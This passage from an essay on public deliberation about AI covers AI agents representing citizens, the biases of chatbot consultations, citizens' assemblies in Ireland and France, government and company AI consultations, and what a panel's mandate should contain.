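|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued in person with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Agent representative | Gave an interview, then an agent argued for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, then one model wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from the questionnaire after each method. It was about 58 per cent when participants compared the three methods side by side, and about 40 per cent in ratings during the discussions.

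Even direct discussion involved only one human, so the study can't show how an agent compares with a real assembly. Participants split evenly when asked to imagine that comparison. The study also measured whether people liked the process, not whether it produced good budgets. One participant felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels object to simulations that replace citizens' participation, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. Their objection rules out using invented citizens as evidence of what the public wants. When a model generates both a pensioner's life story and her opinions, those opinions reflect its training data about pensioners, and real pensioners may have changed their minds since that data was collected. Invented citizens are still useful for testing a procedure cheaply,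 as the discovery about long-winded agents shows.

Agents that represent real people are harder to dismiss, because most people will never attend an assembly. The researchers suggest that agents could also discuss confidential material that a company can't show the public. But a citizen who couldn't see the material couldn't judge whether her agent had understood it. She would also miss the part of deliberation that changes people. Participants moved their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they argued for themselves and 13.9 when an agent argued for them. The small gap suggests that reading a good argument accounts for much of the change. But if the agent changes its position and the citizen doesn't, Lafont's objection applies again, because she is bound by a conclusion she had no part in reaching. The researchers recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace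 it.

### Whose answers, and whose machine

A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign policy institute, credits AI tools with overcoming the "representativeness deficit" of small mini-publics, but having more participants does not in itself make a consultation representative. Suppose a billion chatbot users took part in Landemore's first tier and 60 per cent of them wanted AI to develop faster, while only 40 per cent of the other seven billion people did. The consultation would show a clear majority for faster development, although 58 per cent of the world's population did not want this. The participants in "GM Nation?" were also unrepresentative of the wider public.

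The companies could reduce the problem by drawing a balanced sample from their users and paying local organisations to interview people without an internet connection. They would still miss people in China, where OpenAI, Google and Meta don't offer their chatbots. A consultation meant to ease a race between the United States and China would therefore begin without the Chinese public, unless Chinese companies, to which Landemore also appeals, ran their own part of it.

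The models that summarise the answers have leanings too. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any society surveyed. She suggests using a team of models and letting outsiders inspect a record of their disagreements. This works only if the models differ, and Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's leanings as they debated. A better check is to publish the answers, with names removed, and let a university in Nairobi or Jakarta write its own summary. Organisers could also add 1,000 answers whose balance of opinion they already know and check whether the summary reports it correctly.

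An AI interviewer might also change people's views while asking about them. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models in their experiment to persuade, but a friendly interviewer could have a smaller effect by accident, for instance by asking for reasons only when someone wants stricter rules. Organisers can test for this by randomly assigning people to be interviewed by AI models from different companies or to fill in a plain written form. If people interviewed by one company's model favour light regulation noticeably more than the others do, the organisers should discard that model's interviews. The Taiwanese approach avoids much of this danger because its software keeps time and summarises but doesn't ask anyone to defend a view.

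None of these checks will happen if the company that owns the chatbot also controls the question, the transcripts and the right to publish. Landemore hopes governments and the United Nations will provide funding and official standing in the later tiers, but the most important choices come in the first. An independent body could write the questions before any company saw them and receive the answers directly. A company would then only connect that body with its users, much as a postal service delivers ballot papers without counting them. Asking the companies would show whether any of them would agree to this.

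## Whether governments and companies act on what citizens say

A government or company can ignore what people said in a consultation even when an independent body runs it. How likely it is to do so depends partly on the mandate citizens received before they started.

### Four degrees of influence

Suppose a panel recommends that an official hear every appeal against an AI system's refusal of benefits. The ministry's treatment of that recommendation can reach one of four degrees:

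| Degree | What the ministry does | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Heard | Receives the recommendation and acknowledges it | A published list of what came in |
| Answered | States whether it accepts the recommendation, and why | A written reply to each recommendation |
| Adopted | Changes a law, budget or product to match | A comparison of the change with the recommendation |
| Binding | Must carry it out, whether or not ministers agree | A law or resolution passed beforehand |

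A public answer to its recommendations is often the most a panel should expect. If Lafont is right, citizens who didn't take part have good reason to object when a panel makes the final decision. But an answer is still useful, because a minister who has to explain publicly why claimants don't need a human appeal may realize that she has no good reason for denying them one.

The number of recommendations a government adopts can overstate a citizens' panel's influence, because officials may have already planned to do some of what the panel recommended. If a ministry adopts seven of a panel's ten recommendations but had already planned six of those seven, the panel changed one decision. A panel with only two of its ten recommendations adopted would have changed more if ministers had previously ruled out both. Judging a panel's influence fairly therefore requires a record of what the ministry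 intended before the panel met.

These degrees describe what an authority does after hearing from citizens. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) uses a scale of what the authority promises beforehand. Public participation practitioners developed its five levels: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. At the top level, the authority tells the public, "We will implement what you decide." Authorities seldom promise that much, and two well-known assemblies on subjects other than AI suggest that a smaller promise can achieve more.

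### Ireland's assembly on abortion

From 1983 Ireland's constitution gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, and only a referendum could change that. In July 2016 both houses of the Irish parliament resolved to set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge to consider five subjects, starting with abortion. Under the resolution, a parliamentary committee would examine the assembly's report. The government would then respond to each recommendation and, if it accepted one, say when it expected to hold any referendum. Some opposition politicians suspected ministers of trying to delay a decision.

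The members met over five weekends and voted in April 2017. Eighty-seven per cent thought the constitutional provision should not stay as it was, and 64 per cent thought abortion should be lawful for any reason, most of them favouring a time limit. This went further than many politicians had expected. The committee, which had three months to report, recommended allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks. In May 2018 voters removed the ban by 66 per cent to 34, and abortion services began the following January.

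Even here, parliament did not adopt everything the assembly recommended. Eighty per cent of members wanted abortion to be lawful when the foetus had a serious but non-fatal abnormality, but the law does not include this ground. The assembly also recommended fixed-term parliaments, but no referendum on them followed. Polls had shown for years that most Irish people wanted some relaxation of the abortion ban, so the assembly probably had most effect on how far the change went and on politicians who had been afraid to propose it.

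### France's convention on climate

In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised that the proposals of a Citizens' Convention on Climate would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The convention's 150 members, drawn by lottery, had to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. In June 2020 they delivered 149 proposals. Within days Macron rejected three of them, including a 4 per cent tax on large dividends, and accepted the other 146.

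Ministries and parliament then weakened many of those he had accepted. The members wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours, and the law set the limit at two and a half. In the spring of 2021, while the main climate bill was before parliament, the environmental news site Reporterre counted how the government had treated the proposals:

| Treatment | Share of the 149 proposals |
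|---|---|
| Taken up unchanged | 10% |
| Taken up in an altered form | 37% |
| Rejected | 53% |

The French government used 47 per cent of the convention's proposals and adopted 10 per cent unaltered, so supporters and critics can both cite the same count. The government, which counted measures still in progress, claimed a much higher share. The 10 per cent figure is the fairer test of Macron's promise, because an altered proposal has been through a filter. The 47 per cent figure is more relevant to whether the convention had any influence, though it includes measures that ministers might have taken anyway.

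The number of proposals a government adopts does not measure their effect on the climate. If five of the 149 would have produced half of the savings, a government could adopt the other 144, claim a 97 per cent success rate and still achieve only half of what the members intended. The members met again in February 2021 to rate the government's response, and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

The Irish government had promised only to reply and to give a date, which it could do even if it disagreed with the proposals. Macron had promised to pass on proposals he had not yet seen, on subjects covering most of the economy. Ireland's task was also easier because one constitutional question suits a referendum better than 149 measures on housing, food and transport. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the subject. Even so, an organiser planning a panel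 on AI should expect a sweeping promise to be hard to keep.

### Three governments ask about AI

Most governments that have asked the public about AI used open consultations rather than assemblies. Aaronson and Moreno compared three of them, in Australia, Colombia and the United States. They chose governments that had published the comments, listed all respondents and sorted them by type of person or organisation. They looked at how each government had publicised the consultation, what it gave people to read and whether it showed that it had used any of the comments.

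| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download and run | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Open for comment | June–August 2023 | February–March 2024 | 29 January–6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
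| What followed | A published response after five months | A report that didn't show how comments had shaped it | A final roadmap after six days |

That is about one response for every 50,000 Australians, one for every 700,000 Colombians and one for every million Americans. Who responded and how well they could prepare matter more than the low numbers, which Aaronson and Moreno treat as a failing in themselves. A citizens' assembly involves even fewer people. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened and didn't attach it to the announcement. One respondent complained that it was hard to find.

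Australia did the most to reach people. Besides taking written submissions, it held 11 smaller meetings and a virtual town hall with 345 participants. The consultation coincided with the report of a public inquiry into "Robodebt", a scheme in which the Australian government unlawfully used automated calculations to demand money back from welfare claimants. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made people more willing to respond.

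The researchers found that all three governments had informed and consulted people and acknowledged their comments, but that none had really changed its policy because of them. Colombia's final roadmap credited citizens with improving it, but it kept the structure and content of the draft and did not mark any changes. The ministry told the researchers in 2025 that its technical team had analysed the comments and used the relevant ones. Six days is a short time for that, even with only 73 responses. In the United States, the official in charge told a Washington think tank on 21 March 2024 that his agency had "listened to concerns", six days before the comment period closed.

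The verdict looks too harsh on Australia. Its government published the views it had heard, replied to points from particular submissions (including one from an anonymous individual) and linked public concerns to specific measures. One of these measures was a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards, which ran until the end of September 2024. By the four degrees above, Australians got an answer and perhaps a little more, while Colombians and Americans were only heard. The result was still modest, because people had asked for oversight of AI and the group only gave advice for a few months.

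Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that, on average across its member countries, only 32 per cent of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. Such low expectations give people a reason not to respond to future consultations, as does the distrust of government found in American polls on AI.

### The assembly on AI that Ireland has not held

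Ireland seems the obvious country to hold a citizens' assembly on AI, given its history of holding them on other issues. In December 2025 a parliamentary committee on AI proposed one on "Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology". SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025) lists it among 85 recommendations, along with a register of AI risks and compulsory assessments of high-risk systems in public services. The committee also recommended that a national AI office be running by August 2026. The government already planned to open one by then, so meeting that deadline would not show that the recommendation had any effect.

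On 9 June 2026, the committee repeated its call for a citizens' assembly on AI. Its vice chair, James Geoghegan, belongs to Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. In the party's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argued that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action" and that AI would change enough of Irish life to justify another.

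A week later the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, answered 20 questions about the government's AI strategy together (Oireachtas, 2026). He described 20 objectives, 90 specific commitments and a proposed forum where the government, trade unions and employers would discuss AI at work. He did not mention a citizens' assembly. When a deputy asked him to hear children's views before restricting their use of social media, Martin replied that governments now routinely consulted young people and that there was "no reason we should not do it for AI".

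The government set up new bodies in October, but none that citizens could join by lottery. The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026) reported the creation of a committee of ministers on the regulation and impact of AI. The next day, Martin announced the forum on workplace effects and urged critics of the technology to focus on the positives, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about 'displacement' in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). Meanwhile, *Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'* (Brennan, 2026) reported that the parliamentary committee was finishing a third interim report, which some of its members had allegedly tried to soften.

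On 3 November Geoghegan was still proposing a citizens' assembly, this time on AI's trade-offs (The Irish Times, *Fine Gael considers 'AI dividend tax credit' for businesses*, 2026), which suggests that the government had not agreed to one. Eleven months after the first recommendation, the government had apparently neither convened an assembly nor publicly refused to.

Even a firm government commitment does not guarantee a citizens' assembly. In May 2024, according to the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2024), the Irish government had completed three of the four assemblies it had promised on taking office, and a deputy was asking when the last, on education, would begin. Departments were still drafting detailed replies to the assemblies on Dublin and on biodiversity loss, which had both reported more than a year earlier. In an exchange reproduced in *Citizens' Assembly on Education*, a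 Taoiseach (prime minister) reminded deputies that neither the government nor parliament has to accept every recommendation, and that the first step is to send the report to a committee. That is reasonable, but a slow reply matters more with AI than with most subjects because the technology may change in the meantime. A ministry might already be buying AI agents by the time it answers a panel that advised on chatbots in 2024.

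### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

A company can change its own rules without a new law, so it can respond to citizens faster than a government can, but it has less obligation to do so.

In 2023 OpenAI launched Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that gave ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to test ways of letting the public help decide how AI systems should behave. OpenAI said at the start that the experiments would not bind its decisions. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". She wants such exercises to be much bigger, and her criticism of the programme's scale does not rule out smaller results.

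OpenAI set up a small team to continue its work on public input. In August 2025 the company reported that it had asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly the sample size of an opinion poll, to judge how its models should answer difficult requests. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models are meant to behave. It changed some passages where people disagreed with the document and explained why it was leaving others alone. OpenAI therefore responded to the participants and adopted some of their views, but it also chose the requests, interpreted the disagreements and decided which changes to accept.

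In 2023, Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. It did not use that method for the constitution it published in January 2026, a long description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, was the constitution's main author. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from a handful of outside experts and the model itself, but not from the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude.

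Anthropic consulted an AI system about the document but did not consult the public. Asking the model is sensible because it may reveal where an instruction is confusing. Its approval is weaker evidence that the values are good, because Anthropic trained it. Anthropic could also argue that a document meant to give a model a coherent character should be written by a few people. That is a fair argument against having the public draft it, but it doesn't explain why a panel could not have read the draft, proposed changes and received a written reply, with Askell and her colleagues still deciding the final text.

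### Human control, but by which humans

In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to reach a deal in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

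The deal, to be called the Manchester Compact, would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Citizens' panels have asked for similar measures, but the Compact as announced in November gives citizens no part in writing it or in checking whether governments keep to it. "Human control" could mean control by an official in London or an executive in San Francisco. An AI system that refused someone's claim would then count as under human control even if the claimant had no control over it.

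Governments have yet to negotiate the text, so there is still time to add to it, and people in Britain have already suggested a way to do so. In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public for a day. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that they asked the British government for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. It also cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60 per cent of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. The 99 were not a mini-public, and many of them worked for organisations that officials already consult, which makes it more interesting that they wanted other people consulted too.

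A British panel could consider the Compact's draft a few months before leaders meet, and ministers could publish their reply to the panel with the negotiating text. This would give British citizens some influence over their government's position. The citizens' track that campaigners proposed at the UN dialogue in Geneva is meant to do the same for citizens of many countries, but nothing obliges the G20 to use it.

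### Whether consultation is only cover

Critics suspect that authorities often consult people so that they can say they did. Aaronson and Moreno cite the Canadian scholar Andrew Clement, who in 2023 accused his government of "consultation theatre" over a bill on AI. On this view, a consultation that changes nothing is worse than none, because it gives the decision some public legitimacy and because people who object later are told they had their chance.

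An authority can mislead people about how much citizens influence its policy without making a false statement. A ministry that has already settled its policy on ten questions could hold a citizens' panel on each. If five of the panels happen to agree with it, the ministry can issue a press release about listening to citizens for each of those five and publish the other five reports without publicity. A reader who sees only the press releases will think that citizens decided the policy.

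Defenders of advisory panels reply that panels often have influence by changing the agenda. After hearing a panel, politicians may take up an option they had thought impossible, even if the panel's advice isn't binding. The Irish assembly is the best example, and it also shows that the convener's motives needn't decide the outcome. Even if ministers hoped to postpone the abortion question, they ended up with a detailed proposal, a committee with a deadline and a public waiting for a reply. The Danish parliament's decision on animal gene technology after the 1987 consensus conference may be another case. For products, defenders can point to OpenAI's edits, which a few hundred million people have since encountered without knowing it.

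On AI, the critics have the stronger argument so far. Colombia's consultation closely fits their description, and the American agency left no evidence that could prove them wrong. The defenders' best examples come from abortion and gene technology, while their AI examples are only an expert group in Australia and some revised guidelines at one company. But the critics are objecting to consultations in which the authority promised nothing specific. A panel with a proper mandate might have more influence, and no national government has yet tested one on advanced AI.

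People can tell whether citizens influenced a decision or were used to justify one already made if the authority publishes its plan twice. Before citizens meet, it publishes the current plan and lists the parts it is willing to change. Afterwards, it publishes the final plan, marks the changes, and notes which recommendation led to each. If the list is empty, there is no point in citizens meeting.

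### What the mandate should contain

A promise made beforehand is useful only if someone can later check whether the authority kept it. Nobody can check "We will listen", and "without filter" was also impossible to check in practice because nobody had agreed how much rewriting counted as filtering. A ministry that convenes a panel on automated benefits could promise to accept, amend or reject each recommendation in writing, and to give a reason whenever it amends or rejects one. This would not commit the ministry to any policy, so ministers who fear an awkward result would have less reason to refuse to make the promise.

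The mandate should also name who receives the report. Macron's promise depended heavily on him personally. Irish assemblies have a firmer basis because both houses of parliament set them up by resolution and they operate independently of the government, as Martin explained in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). A minister may lose office while the panel is still meeting, but a parliamentary committee will still be there and can ask her successor for the reply. For a company, the recipient could be a named executive or the board, with a copy to an outside body that is free to publish it.

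A deadline matters because an authority loses little by delaying its reply. The Irish committee on abortion had three months, whereas the departments answering the later assemblies took more than a year. Four months would probably be enough for a ministry to estimate the cost of a few dozen recommendations. If some need longer, it can name them and give a new date. A company that releases a new model every few months should reply before the next one comes out, because after that the panel's advice will be about a product that customers can no longer buy.

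Follow-up by members is the condition that authorities most often leave out. Even the Irish abortion assembly gave its members no formal part in what came next. The French members did meet again, and the public learned something from their marks that the government's own count had not shown, but the members had no power to make ministers respond. A parliamentary committee could provide that power by inviting ten members back after six months and calling the minister to meet them. The ten would be drawn by lot so that the keenest don't speak for everyone, and they would ask the minister what had happened to each recommendation.
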